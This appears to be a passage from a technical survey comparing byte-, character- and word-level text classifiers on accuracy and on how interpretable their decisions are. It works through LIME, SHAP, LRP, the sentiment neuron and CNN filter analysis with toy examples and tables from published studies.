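The 2025 and 2026 studies that directly compare byte-level and subword transformers on classification are small or poorly matched, and they don't show that byte input improves accuracy on ordinary topic or sentiment tasks.

In *Token-free Models for Sarcasm Detection*, Agarwal, Sonawane and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned T5, CANINE and two sizes of ByT5 to recognise sarcasm in tweets and news headlines. The table gives accuracy in percent.

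| Dataset | T5 (subword) | CANINE (characters) | ByT5 small (bytes) | ByT5 base (bytes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets | 72.39 | 72.88 | 65.73 | 69.22 |
| News headlines | 89.10 | 88.28 | 89.87 | 85.59 |

Agarwal and colleagues concluded that models without a tokenizer do better on both datasets, but only the best of the three beat T5 on each. T5 won the other four comparisons, by up to 6.7 points. CANINE's win on the tweets amounts to about nine of 1,800, which could easily be chance, and the small ByT5's win on the headlines to about 44 of 5,700. The larger ByT5 did worse than the small one on headlines, which suggests that the training settings didn't suit it. Because their computing power was limited, Agarwal and colleagues cut off long tweets, which may have lowered the byte-level models' accuracy.

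Most of the tweets that only T5 misclassified contained emoji, misspellings, abbreviations or slang, which fits the earlier evidence on informal spelling. Hashtags made little difference, because T5's tokenizer usually split the joined words correctly.

Fountzoulas built a byte-level classifier without attention, so its computation grows in proportion to the length of the text. It has only 469,000 weights and was not pretrained. It had a 7.6% error rate on AG News, which is better than the 29-layer character-level network from 2016 but no better than fastText. On IMDB, a set of long film reviews, it reached 88.5% accuracy. An earlier version that used tokens reached 87.0%, though the two versions differ in much more than their input.

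The same work shows that input length can affect accuracy. In another IMDB experiment, a byte-level transformer scored 82.1% with 1,024 bytes per review and ran out of memory on one graphics card with more. An early version of the attention-free model scored 83.7% at the same limit and 85.1% with 4,096 bytes.

Results also vary between classification tasks. *Optimal Turkish Subword Strategies at Scale* (2026) reports that a character-level model classified the sentiment of Turkish sentences with 84.3% accuracy but could barely tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. It scored 0.08 on that task, on a scale where 0 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. A few letters are often enough to identify a positive or negative word, whereas grammar depends on how the whole sentence fits together.

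The best-matched classification test is still the Korean one from the previous section. On film reviews, characters did no better than subword tokens, and separate letters did slightly worse.

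## Why are character-level decisions hard to explain?

If a word-level classifier labels "terible service, never again" as negative because of the word "never", a reader can understand that reason and dispute it. A character-level classifier receives the same review as 28 symbols, none of which means anything by itself.

The designers of the first character-level networks saw the lack of words as an advantage. Zhang and colleagues took their results as a strong indication that language is "a signal no different from any other kind", such as sound or images. Conneau and colleagues called characters "the atomic representation of a sentence, same as pixels for images", and compared the 16 numbers that represent each character to the red, green and blue values of a pixel.

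The comparison with pixels also suggests why character-level decisions are hard to explain. People don't explain why a photo shows a cat by listing individual pixels. Letters add a further difficulty, because changing one letter can turn "never" into "fever", while a small change to one pixel leaves a picture looking the same.

### Scoring one letter at a time

Suppose an attribution method gives the "v" in "never" a high score for "negative". A reader can't judge whether that score is sensible, because people don't think of single letters as positive or negative. The "v" in "service" may get a very different score, since the network also responds to the surrounding letters. Subword tokens can be hard to interpret too, which is why *Interpreto* (2025), a software library for explaining transformers, scores whole words by default.

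The evidence also lies in combinations of letters. For example, a network might add 1 to its score for "negative" when it detects the complete string "never", but nothing for part of it. Deleting any one of the five letters lowers the score by 1, so each letter gets an attribution of 1. The attributions add up to 5, although the whole word contributed only 1.

Deleting a letter also creates a new string. Deleting the "n" from "never" leaves "ever", a real word with a different meaning, and deleting the "v" leaves "neer", which probably appeared in the training data only as a rare typo. A developer could replace the letter with a blank instead, but the 2015 network represents a blank and a space with the same column of zeros. Blanking the "v" would therefore split "never" into "ne" and "er", and the attribution would include the network's response to those strange fragments.

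Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) argue in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* that attributions based on unfamiliar inputs can be misleading. The model hasn't been trained to respond to such inputs, so its output depends partly on its random starting weights. In their example, a version of BERT learns the sentiment of single words. To explain a decision, a developer replaces the word with a mask symbol, but that symbol never appeared alone in the training data. Two copies of the model with different starting weights could therefore give the same word different attributions.

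Hase and colleagues studied models that take tokens, so this problem isn't unique to characters. "Terible, never again" is also an odd review, but it still contains three whole words. Removing random characters destroys most words. If each character in the example review has an even chance of removal, all five letters of "never" survive in only one sample out of 32, and about 92% of the samples contain no complete word from the review.

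Hase and colleagues train their models on such inputs. For each training text, they add a copy that has the same label but keeps only 5% to 50% of the tokens. This made their models much more robust to missing tokens, and accuracy fell by only 0.7 points on average across six datasets. The method would probably work less well with characters, because a copy of our review with 20% of its characters would have five or six left, hardly enough to learn a label from.

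### 16 subsets or 268 million

Removing one unit at a time can't show how units work together, so the best-known attribution methods remove several at once. Each unit can either stay or go, which means that a text with $n$ units has $2^n$ subsets. For the example review, that gives

$$2^4 = 16 \text{ subsets of words}, \qquad 2^{28} = 268{,}435{,}456 \text{ subsets of characters.}$$

If the classifier takes one millisecond per input, testing every subset of words takes 16 milliseconds, while testing every subset of characters takes about three days.

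Even with words, this is practical only for very short texts. An average AG News item has 45 words, and testing all $2^{45}$ subsets at the same speed would take more than 1,000 years. For most texts, a developer has to test a sample of the subsets, whether the units are words or characters.

LIME is one way to do this. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed it to work with any classifier. It makes many copies of the text, removes a random selection of words from each, and runs the classifier on every copy. It then gives each copy $z$ a weight that depends on its distance $D$ from the original text:

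$$\pi(z) = \exp(-D^2/\sigma^2)$$

The constant $\sigma$ controls how quickly the weight falls. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and the cosine distance that Ribeiro and colleagues suggest for text, a copy of our review that lacks one word has a weight of 0.93. A copy with only one word left has a weight of 0.37.

Finally, LIME looks for a simple linear model $g$ that imitates the classifier $f$ on these copies, by making the following sum as small as possible:

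$$\sum_z \pi(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z)\big)^2$$

The number this linear model gives each word is that word's attribution. LIME limits how many words get an attribution, so that the list is short enough to read.

Ribeiro and colleagues use words as the units for text, whatever input the classifier takes, but a developer could use characters instead. In one of their timing examples, LIME uses 5,000 samples, enough to test each of the 16 word subsets hundreds of times but at most one in 54,000 of the character subsets.

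SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced, borrows a formula from game theory for dividing a reward among players. The attribution for unit $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\big[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\big]$$

Here $M$ is the number of units, and the sum covers every subset $S$ that leaves out unit $i$. The formula is equivalent to adding the units one by one in every possible order and averaging how much the output changes when unit $i$ is added. In the imaginary network that detects "never", the score rises when the last of the five letters is added. Each letter is last in a fifth of the orders, so each gets 0.2.

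These attributions add up to 1, as they should. Lundberg and Lee proved that only these additive scores have the correct total, give absent units zero, and never lower a unit's score when its contribution to the model grows. But a reader who sees 0.2 on each of five letters can't tell that four of them without the fifth would have had no effect.

The exact formula needs all $2^M$ subsets. A faster version, Kernel SHAP, fits a linear model to a sample, as LIME does, but gives a copy with $s$ remaining units the weight

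$$\pi(s) = \frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{s}\,s\,(M-s)}$$

For the four words, the weight is 1/4 if one or three remain and 1/8 if two remain. For the 28 characters, it is 1/28 if one remains and about three billionths if 14 remain. Since most subsets have such tiny weights, Kernel SHAP samples those with larger weights more often, as *A k-additive Choquet integral-based approach to approximate the SHAP values* (2022) explains. With 28 characters, about 13% of its samples would contain only one character, and it isn't clear what a classifier's output for "v" alone could reveal about a restaurant review.

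### How many samples are enough?

Explaining a character-level decision takes less computation than the number of possible character subsets suggests. If only a few characters matter and their effects add up, a method can find them by testing a small fraction of the subsets.

Karakaya and Ercetin (2026), in *The Query Channel*, calculated how many samples such a method needs. They treat the explanation as a message and each run of the classifier as a noisy transmission that carries a limited amount of information. If $k$ of $d$ units matter, identifying them takes

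$$H = \log_2 \binom{d}{k} \text{ bits.}$$

If each run provides at most $C$ bits, no method can reliably find the right units with fewer than $H/C$ runs, however much computation it uses.

Suppose the decision about our review depends on "never" and "again". Identifying these two words among four takes 2.6 bits, because six pairs are possible. Identifying their ten characters among 28 takes 23.6 bits, because 13,123,110 sets of ten are possible. If each run provides half a bit, the minimum is six runs with words and 48 with characters. Characters therefore need about eight times as many runs in this example, even though 28 characters have almost 17 million times as many subsets of any size as four words.

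With a fixed number of runs of the model, splitting the input too finely can still make an explanation fail. Karakaya and Ercetin tested this on a photograph of an astronaut, using an artificial model that measured the brightness of the face. They divided the photo into regions and used 300 runs to estimate which regions mattered. The results were good with far fewer than 150 regions but became almost useless as the number approached 300. With 800 runs, they could locate the face using about 60 regions, but not using about 10,000 separate pixels.

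They suggest that splitting text into too many tokens could cause the same failure, but they leave the experiment for future work. If text follows the same pattern as the photo, 300 runs would be plenty for the 45 words of an average AG News item but too few for its 219 characters. LIME's 5,000 samples would be enough for both. The limit would matter mainly for long texts and for large models that take a lot of compute to run thousands of times.

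Interactions between letters are probably a more serious problem than the number of runs. In another simulation, Karakaya and Ercetin made some of the model's output depend on pairs of units. Methods similar to LIME and Kernel SHAP kept choosing the wrong units, even when the pairs had less influence than the separate units. Letters within a word can interact much more strongly than that. A linear model with one number per letter can't represent a network that responds to all five letters of "never" but not to any four of them. More runs would make those numbers more precise, but the linear model still couldn't represent the interaction.

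### Which problems come from the network?

Some of these difficulties come from the characters themselves. A character has no meaning alone, a text has about five times as many characters as words, and removing a few characters can destroy a word. But how hard it is to find out what a network has learned depends more on the network than on its input.

*Charagram* (2016) describes a model with a fixed list of character n-grams, each with its own vector. The model represents a text by adding up the vectors for the n-grams it contains. A developer can look up the vector for "ible", for example, and see how it affects the result. The filters in a convolutional network aren't labeled with n-grams in this way, and *Charagram* notes that training pushes each filter to respond to several similar patterns.

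Filters in word-level networks don't have labels either. A filter that covers three words with 300-number embeddings has 900 weights and responds to any three words whose embeddings fit those weights well enough. A phrase containing "never again" might produce a high result, but so might thousands of other phrases. Recurrent networks, such as LSTMs, have a similar problem. *Understanding Hidden Memories of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2017) describes the relationship between words and the networks' internal units as many-to-many, meaning that each unit responds to many words and each word affects many units.

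Berman, Merritt and colleagues write in *What You Read is What You Classify* (2026) that no easily understood explanation methods exist for token inputs such as text. They argue that most methods don't extend well to sequences in which both local details and long-range connections matter. The first claim seems too strong, since most people can understand a list of highlighted words. But the list doesn't show how the network combined the words. If "never" and "again" both have high scores, a reader can't tell whether the network recognised the phrase or responded to each word separately.

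Byte-level networks may also develop something like words internally. Wang and colleagues had their 1-billion-weight byte model copy strings of English words with the spaces removed. In the middle layers, attention concentrated on a few positions near the ends of the original words, and the model used the same position for several letters in a row.

Attention patterns alone don't prove that the model relies on these positions, so Wang and colleagues also changed the model's computation. In seven of its 28 layers, they replaced each group of about four bytes with a single average. Without retraining, the model did almost as well as before on several tasks, while the same change made a subword model much worse. This is good evidence that the later layers can work with larger pieces than bytes. But a smaller byte model chose where the groups began and ended, so they don't necessarily match words.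 The experiment also didn't identify which pieces lead to a particular label.

### Single units that people can read

Some networks that take characters or bytes contain individual units with an obvious meaning. Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, trained LSTMs to predict the next character in *War and Peace* and in the Linux source code. Each memory cell in an LSTM stores a number and updates it after every character.

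One cell measured the length of a line, with a value that started high after each line break and fell gradually until the next. Other cells switched on inside quotation marks or comments, or increased in value as code became more deeply indented. The quotation cell worked over about 230 characters, even though training could only adjust the network for connections up to 100 characters long, so it had learned a general rule about quotation marks.

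These are selected examples, and most cells don't have such a clear role. *Visualisation and 'diagnostic classifiers'* (2017) warns that it is hard to draw definite conclusions by inspecting single cells, and that the method becomes less useful as networks get larger.

In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) of OpenAI trained an LSTM with 4,096 units to predict the next byte in 82 million Amazon reviews, without giving it sentiment labels. They then trained a linear classifier on the units' values at the end of each review and noticed that one unit closely followed whether the review was positive or negative.

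Radford and colleagues classified IMDB film reviews with 92.30% accuracy using only that unit and a cut-off value. Using all 4,096 units raised accuracy to 92.88%, and a strong earlier classifier based on runs of up to three words had reached 91.87%. When they fixed the unit's value at the positive end, the network wrote positive reviews, and when they fixed it at the negative end, it wrote mostly negative ones.

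The unit's value changes as the network processes a review, so a developer can plot it to see where the sentiment shifts. The plot is a readable explanation even though the network has no list of words, but it doesn't show how the network computed the value from the letters. If the value drops at the final "r" of "never", the earlier letters also contributed to the drop.

Radford and colleagues concluded that the unit held almost all the information the network had retained about sentiment. Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, tested this by training new classifiers with and without the unit. The table gives accuracy in percent. Donnelly and Roegiest divided the IMDB data differently, so their results on it differ slightly from the original ones.

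| Dataset | All units | All except the sentiment unit | Sentiment unit only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Sentiment Treebank | 91.76 | 91.87 | 88.52 |
| Rotten Tomatoes film reviews | 87.52 | 86.96 | 84.52 |
| Amazon customer reviews | 91.38 | 90.72 | 88.33 |
| IMDB film reviews | 92.28 | 91.77 | 91.46 |

Leaving out the sentiment unit lowered accuracy by at most 0.7 points, so other units must contain much of the same information. Donnelly and Roegiest also trained 1,000 classifiers on the Stanford data, each with 100 randomly chosen units, and most of them did better than the sentiment unit alone.

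These results show that the sentiment unit isn't necessary, but they don't show that the original classifier ignored it, because each new classifier could learn to use other units instead. Using 100 random units may give higher accuracy than using the sentiment unit, but nobody could read those 100 units as an explanation.

Donnelly and Roegiest found that the accuracy of the classifier with all the units fell from 91.76% to 52.17%, close to guessing, when they added "Wonderful" to the end of every Stanford test sentence. This happened because the classifier used only the units' values at the end of the text. A classifier that averaged each unit's values over the whole text still got 89.13% right, so the drop came from the classifier's design, not from byte-level input.

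Transformers that take subword tokens also represent sentiment internally, but across many units instead of in one. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) found sentiment in a direction, meaning a weighted sum of units. When they removed this direction from a model that was classifying film reviews, the model lost 76% of its above-chance accuracy. If chance is 50%, a model that started at 90% accuracy would fall to about 60%.

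Nearly half of that loss came from removing the direction only at commas, where the model had stored sentiment information from the surrounding words for later use. If a model does the same with "terible service, never again", a faithful explanation of its decision would have to mention the comma, which most readers would consider irrelevant.

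## What do word-level inputs let a person see, and at what cost?

The simplest word-level classifiers don't need a separate explanation method, because a person can check the whole calculation. For example, the table shows how a linear bag-of-words model with two labels scores the review "good food but slow, slow service". It lists each word's count, its weight for "negative" and the product of the two.

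| Word | Count | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| good | 1 | −0.8 | −0.8 |
| food | 1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| but | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| slow | 2 | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| service | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The contributions add up to 0.9. If the model's constant is −0.2, the score is 0.7, which gives "negative" a probability of about 67%. The table is a faithful explanation because nothing else enters the calculation. A reader can also use it to work out how a different review would score. With only one "slow", the score falls to 0 and the probability to 50%. Without "good", the score rises to 1.5 and the probability to 82%.

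The table doesn't show why the weights have these values. "But" probably counts as negative, with a weight of 0.3, because complaints often follow it. Each weight is also the same in every context, so "good" would lower the score by 0.8 even in "not good".

Still, few other models are this easy to check. *Explaining the unique nature of individual gait patterns with deep learning*, a study of how people walk, gives this transparency as a main reason linear models are so common in science. *Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations* (2025) uses linear classifiers as a reference for which words in a text are evidence for a label, and compares language models' explanations with that reference.

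### Tracing a score back through a network

A developer can trace the score of a convolutional neural network (CNN) back to the input words, even though the network has no table of word weights. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) does this one layer at a time. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* introduced the method for images in 2015, and *What is relevant in a text document?* (Arras, Horn and colleagues, 2017) adapted it to a word-level CNN.

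Their network gives each word an embedding of 300 numbers and applies one layer of filters. It keeps each filter's highest result in the whole text, and a final layer turns those results into one score per label. LRP starts from the score for one label and divides it among the units in the layer below, then divides those amounts again until it reaches the input. The total stays the same at every step, which is the conservation rule:

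$$\text{score} = \sum_j R_j = \sum_t \sum_j R_{j,t} = \sum_t \sum_i R_{i,t}$$

Here $R$ is the relevance, $t$ is a position in the text, $j$ is a filter and $i$ is one of the numbers in a word's embedding.

A toy network with two filters, each two words wide, is small enough to work through by hand. It uses the two-number embeddings from the first section: (0.1, 0.4) for "service", (−0.8, 0.3) for "never" and (−0.2, 0.5) for "again". "Terible" is out of vocabulary, so its embedding is (0, 0). Filter A has the weights (−1, 1) for both words. Filter B has (1, 1) for the first word and (0, 1) for the second. These are the results for our example review:

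| Word pair | Filter A | Filter B |
|---|---|---|
| terible service | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| service never | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| never again | 1.8 | 0 |

Max-pooling keeps 1.8 from filter A and 0.8 from filter B. If the final layer multiplies these by 1 and 0.5, the score for "negative" is 1.8 + 0.4 = 2.2.

LRP now goes backwards. Filter A contributed 1.8 to the score and filter B contributed 0.4, so those are their relevances. At max-pooling, the rule is winner-take-all:

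$$R_{j,t} = \begin{cases} R_j & \text{if position } t \text{ had the highest result for filter } j \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

"Never again" therefore gets all of filter A's 1.8, and "service never" gets all of filter B's 0.4. Within each pair, LRP divides the relevance in proportion to how much each embedding number added to the filter's result. For filter A, the two numbers for "never" added 0.8 and 0.3, and those for "again" added 0.2 and 0.5. For filter B, "service" added 0.5 and "never" added 0.3, so LRP gives "service" 0.25 and "never" 0.15.

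The last step adds up the relevance of all the numbers in a word's embedding:

$$R_t = \sum_i R_{i,t}$$

"Never" gets 0.8 + 0.3 + 0.15 = 1.25, "again" gets 0.7, "service" gets 0.25 and "terible" gets nothing. These add up to 2.2, as the conservation rule requires. (A real network also has constants to divide up, and Arras and colleagues add a small stabilising term so that they never divide by a number close to zero.)

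Word-level input helps the reader at this last step. Most people can't interpret the 300 numbers in an embedding, but they all belong to one word, so their relevance scores can be added up and assigned to that word. LRP also needs only one backward pass through the network, while methods like LIME run the classifier thousands of times.

The conservation rule doesn't guarantee a good explanation, since giving all 2.2 to "service" would satisfy it too. Winner-take-all also ignores a filter's second-highest result. If we delete "again" by setting its embedding to zero, the score falls by only 0.4, although the word's relevance is 0.7, because "service never" then gives filter A its highest result.

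LRP now works on more than simple networks. Transformers need special rules to keep the scores stable, and *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) uses a set of these rules to score tokens. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) describes a version that needs no model-specific code and handled all but one of 31,465 operations in 15 models for text, images and sound.

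### Same accuracy, different words

Arras and colleagues compared their CNN with a linear support vector machine (SVM), a model whose weights leave the widest possible margin between labels. The task was to identify which of 20 online discussion groups a post came from, using the 20 Newsgroups collection. They trained the models on 11,314 posts and tested them on 7,532 later ones. The SVM's inputs were TF-IDF-weighted counts of 70,631 words.

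The best CNN, with filters two words wide, classified 80.19% of the test posts correctly, and the linear model classified 80.10% correctly, a difference of about seven posts. The close result is unsurprising with so little training data, since Zhang and colleagues had found linear models hard to beat even on much larger datasets.

The two models highlighted very different words, though. Arras and colleagues computed word scores for the medicine label on a post from the space group that both models classified correctly. The linear model gave large positive or negative scores to "the", "is" and "of", and it counted "sickness", "mental" and "distress" as evidence against medicine. The CNN highlighted fewer words, and more of them related to the topic.

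Arras and colleagues also listed the words with the highest scores for each label across the whole test set. In a 2016 preprint of the study, they gave "spacecraft" and "orbit" as the CNN's top words for space, and "symptoms" and "treatments" for medicine. The linear model's top 20 for space included "pat", "henry" and "nicho". "Henry" occurs 201 times in the training posts, and 79.1% of those occurrences are in the space group. "Nicho" occurs in nine training posts, all about space. The linear model's list for medicine included "she", mainly because one test post used it 18 times.

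The linear model's scores are an exact account of its calculation, so the CNN's explanations aren't necessarily better just because they seem more plausible. "Henry" is an implausible reason to classify a text as being about space, but the linear model does use it as evidence. The names probably belong to people who often posted about space, so seeing them helps a developer recognize that the classifier may do worse on posts from another website.

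The setup also favoured the CNN. Its embeddings came from a model trained on a large amount of other text, so it could give a score to "weightlessness", which never occurs in the training posts. The linear model ignored that word. And the TF-IDF formula that Arras and colleagues used has a minimum multiplier of 1:

$$1 + \log\frac{1+N}{1+n_w}$$

Here $N$ is the number of training posts and $n_w$ is the number that contain the word. This version multiplies the count of a word found in every post by 1, rather than by zero as in the first section, so "the" keeps its full count. Arras and colleagues acknowledge that this partly explains the scores for common words. They did not remove such words before training, a routine step that would have made the linear model's explanations easier to read.

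Both models take words as input and have nearly the same accuracy, so input type and accuracy can't account for the difference in their explanations. The model's design and what it learned before training also affect what a person sees.

### Deleting the highlighted words

On-topic words may appeal to people even if the CNN did not rely on them. To test whether it did, Arras and colleagues deleted up to 50 words from each of the 4,963 test posts that had at least 100 words, and classified the posts again. They deleted a word by setting its embedding to zero. The network had already been trained on inputs with zero embeddings, because out-of-vocabulary words have them too.

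They compared LRP with random deletion and with sensitivity analysis, which scores a word by how steeply the output changes when its embedding changes slightly:

$$R_{i,t} = \left(\frac{\partial\, \text{score}}{\partial x_{i,t}}\right)^2$$

In a linear model, this is the weight squared. For the restaurant review at the start of this section, "good" would get 0.64 and "slow" 0.49, although "slow" contributed more and "good" pointed towards the other label.

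Arras and colleagues deleted words from correctly classified posts, starting with the most relevant, and accuracy fell fastest when they ranked the words with LRP. In misclassified posts, they then deleted the words that LRP scored as the strongest evidence against the right label. This raised accuracy more than using sensitivity analysis or deleting words at random, and sensitivity analysis did worse than random deletion. LRP also did best when they deleted the words that most supported the wrong label.

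These results are good evidence that LRP finds words the CNN uses. They don't show that the CNN is easier to explain than the linear model, because Arras and colleagues ran the test only on CNNs. Results from the linear model wouldn't be comparable anyway, because deleting a word means something different in each model. *Looking Deeper into Deep Learning Model* (2018) also tested explanations of a word-level CNN on texts including Yelp reviews and customer complaints, and found that LRP was better at identifying the features behind a prediction.

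The choice of explanation method matters less if a reader looks only at the top word. LRP and sensitivity analysis gave the same most relevant word for the CNN in 81.9% of 1,165 test posts from three groups. They gave the same top two words in 42.6% of the posts, and the same top four in only 4.0%.

### A score for explanatory power

To compare the CNN with the linear model, Arras and colleagues proposed an explanatory power index. It represents each post as a list of numbers in which the most relevant words count most. For the CNN, this list is the sum of the post's word embeddings, each multiplied by that word's relevance. For the linear model, it is the list of word relevances.

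They then used a nearest-neighbour classifier to label half of the summaries, each by a vote among the most similar summaries in the other half. The index is the classifier's accuracy, averaged over ten random splits, with the number of neighbours that works best.

| Summary | Index |
|---|---|
| CNN, separate relevance for each number in the embedding | 0.8076 |
| Linear model, one relevance per word | 0.7978 |
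| CNN, one relevance per word | 0.7847 |
| Word counts with TF-IDF, no model | 0.7592 |
| Embeddings with TF-IDF, no model | 0.6816 |

Arras and colleagues concluded from the first two rows that the CNN has more explanatory power than the linear model. Its lead is about one percentage point and significant only at the 10% level. The lead also depends on keeping 300 separate relevances for each word, too many for a person to read. With one relevance per word, as in a highlighted text, the CNN scores lower than the linear model.

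The index isn't a measure of human understanding either, because no person takes part in the test. An explanation can score well even if a reader learns only the predicted label from it. Each summary uses the relevances for the label that the model predicted, so it contains information about the prediction. If the explanation were just a code word for that label, nearest neighbours would share a predicted label, and since the models are right about 80% of the time, the index would be about 0.80.

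### What a word-level filter detects

LRP explains one decision at a time. In *Understanding Convolutional Neural Networks for Text Classification*, Jacovi, Sar Shalom and Goldberg (2018) instead tried to describe what each filter in a word-level CNN detects in general. They used filters two to four words wide and trained on three review datasets, including Yelp polarity.

Max-pooling selects the top-scoring phrase for every filter, even if nothing in the text fits the filter's pattern. In a positive product review, one filter for negative phrases scored highest on "looking and offers". An explanation that lists every filter's top-scoring phrase would include that one as evidence of a complaint.

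Jacovi and colleagues reasoned that each filter must have a threshold below which its result doesn't matter. They assigned each filter to the label it supports most, then found the lowest threshold above which the network's prediction matched that label at least 75% of the time. To test this, they replaced every pooled result below its filter's threshold with zero. This removed about 44% of the pooled results on a set of short film reviews, and accuracy rose slightly. So nearly half of the phrases selected by pooling didn't matter to the prediction, and an explanation can leave them out.

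They also split each filter's result into one number per word, much as LRP does. The table shows a filter from a network trained on electronics reviews.

| Phrase | First word | Second word | Third word | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| is extremely useful | 2.3 | 3.24 | 3.96 | 9.5 |
| is not useful | 2.3 | −3.4 | 3.96 | 2.86 |
| is extremely limited | 2.3 | 3.24 | −2.8 | 2.74 |

The filter responds to praise, and "not" in the second position cancels most of the response. You could make the same kind of table for a character-level filter, but each column would be a letter.

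A single filter often detects several kinds of phrase. Jacovi and colleagues took the phrases that passed one Yelp filter's threshold and grouped them by which word positions contributed most. In 83% of them, the last word contributed most, as in "was super intriguing" and "also well worth". The other 17% began with words like "go wrong", which fit a filter for positive reviews because people on Yelp mostly use them in "can't go wrong". A developer who looked only at the filter's highest-scoring phrases might miss this second group.

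The filters also respond to phrases that nobody writes. Jacovi and colleagues built strings by picking the highest-scoring word for each position separately. The highest-scoring phrase in actual reviews scored about 30% less than these strings, on average. Someone could therefore mislead the network with a few odd words, and a description based on real phrases wouldn't reveal that weakness.

Word-level inputs also let a developer use what linguists and dictionaries already record about words, such as their part of speech. In *Analyzing and Interpreting Convolutional Neural Networks in NLP*, Koupaee and Wang (2018) averaged a CNN's filter results by part of speech. Adjectives and adverbs ranked highest in sentiment classification, while pronouns ranked highest in distinguishing opinions about a film from descriptions of its plot. Each filter covered only one word, so the results can't show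 whether the network combined "not" with the word after it.

A person can also trace readable patterns back to the training data. Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable Text Classification Using CNN and Max-pooling*, studied a network that classifies questions by the type of answer they need. It classified "how long would it take to get from earth to mars?" as asking for a number, with more than 99% confidence, because of the words "how long". The words "it take to" slightly supported a different label. When Cheng and colleagues searched the training questions for that pattern, they found "what does it take to become a lawyer?", which has that other label. A developer could then add or correct training examples.

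### What word-level input leaves out

An explanation can only include what the model received. In our example review, the model did not receive "terible", so the word correctly has zero relevance. But a customer who sees the explanation would probably think the software had overlooked the most important word.

Jacovi and colleagues' explanations contain phrases like "UNK fits perfectly", where UNK stands for any word outside the vocabulary. A developer could restore the original word to make the phrase easier to read, but that would suggest the network had used the word itself, when it only used the fact that some unknown word came before "fits perfectly".

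A classifier can use a much smaller vocabulary and lose little accuracy. *Interpreting convolutional networks trained on textual data* (2020) reports that a CNN trained on the most important 5% of its vocabulary (1,169 of 23,363 words) had a test accuracy of 84.42%, compared with 85.33% for the full vocabulary and 64.29% for a random 5%. A list of 1,169 words is also short enough for one person to read. But a developer has to know which words are important, and most limited vocabularies keep the most frequent words instead.

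In Chinese, the words in an explanation also depend on a segmentation program. When the program treats 利息费用 ("interest expense") as one word, as in the example from Meng and colleagues, a reader can't see from the explanation whether "interest" or "expense" mattered. If a different program splits the phrase, both the model and the explanation change.

Preparing text for a word-level model can also remove evidence. Arras and colleagues kept only units that contained at least one letter, which deletes numbers and dates. This does little harm when the task is to recognise a discussion group, but in a medical record it would delete a blood pressure of 68/40. That example comes from *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026), which scores whole words because people reason in words.

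Spelling matters most in tasks that depend on how someone writes, such as identifying the author of a text. Researchers have long used character n-grams, which are short runs of characters, for these tasks. *Authorship identification under domain shift* (2023), a survey, describes experiments that divided three-character n-grams into types. In one collection, n-grams from the middle of a word, such as "umm", were among the best, scoring 61.0, while one type containing punctuation scored only 12.4. The survey adds that it is less clear why character n-grams work than why common words like "the" do. So the useful evidence is in pieces of text that a word-level model doesn't receive separately and that a reader would struggle to interpret.

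### Has anyone measured the trade directly?

A search of research preprints found no study that compares character-level and word-level input on both accuracy and explanation quality, using the same data. One may exist elsewhere, but the evidence for the supposed trade-off seems to come mainly from separate studies of accuracy and of explanations.

In the closest study found, Cheng and colleagues classified 13,525 pieces of Chinese customer feedback about taxis into seven categories. With only the titles as input, a word-level LSTM was 76.0% accurate and a character-level one 74.2%, a difference of about 24 titles in the test set. Their own character-level CNN reached 82.5%. They also published a picture of how much each character in one question contributed to each category. For example, the characters for "intelligent" counted toward the category for the company's technology, and those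 for "scheduling mode" toward the category for its drivers.

That example is readable, and it comes from a character-level model that was more accurate than the word-level ones. But Chinese characters usually have a meaning, so the example is weak evidence about English letters. Cheng and colleagues also didn't score the quality of their explanations or make the same picture for a word-level model.

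*ICE* (2026) provides some indirect evidence about smaller units by testing explanations of subword models in several languages. GPT-2's explanations had a faithfulness score of 66% in Hindi, where its tokenizer produces 8.1 tokens per word, and only 15.8% in French, where it produces 1.8. One would expect the opposite, because splitting a word into many pieces spreads its attribution thinly over them. The texts differed between languages, so this isn't a clean comparison, but splitting words isn't the only thing that affects faithfulness.

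Resck, Raimundo and Poco (2024), in *Exploring the Trade-off Between Model Performance and Explanation Plausibility of Text Classifiers*, measured accuracy against readability without changing the input level. They used datasets in which people had marked the words that justify each label, and trained classifiers with two goals:

$$\mathcal{L} = w_1 \mathcal{L}_{\text{labels}} + w_2 \mathcal{L}_{\text{marked words}}, \qquad w_1 + w_2 = 1$$

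The first part penalises wrong labels, and the second penalises a model that doesn't respond more strongly to the marked words than to random words from the same text. Resck and colleagues varied the two weights to get a series of models, then picked one with a good balance. They measured plausibility by how well LIME's scores matched the marked words. The table shows the change from ordinary training, in percentage points.

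| Dataset | Model | Accuracy | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | DistilBERT | −0.80 | +1.11 |
| Hate speech | BERT-Mini | −0.84 | +2.46 |
| Hate speech | TF-IDF, linear | −9.35 | +6.96 |
| Film reviews | DistilBERT | −0.28 | +0.50 |
| Film reviews | BERT-Mini | +0.28 | +0.39 |
| Film reviews | TF-IDF, linear | +0.56 | +0.85 |
| Tweets | DistilBERT | +0.09 | +1.32 |
| Tweets | BERT-Mini | +0.37 | +0.64 |
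| Tweets | TF-IDF, linear | +0.24 | +0.40 |

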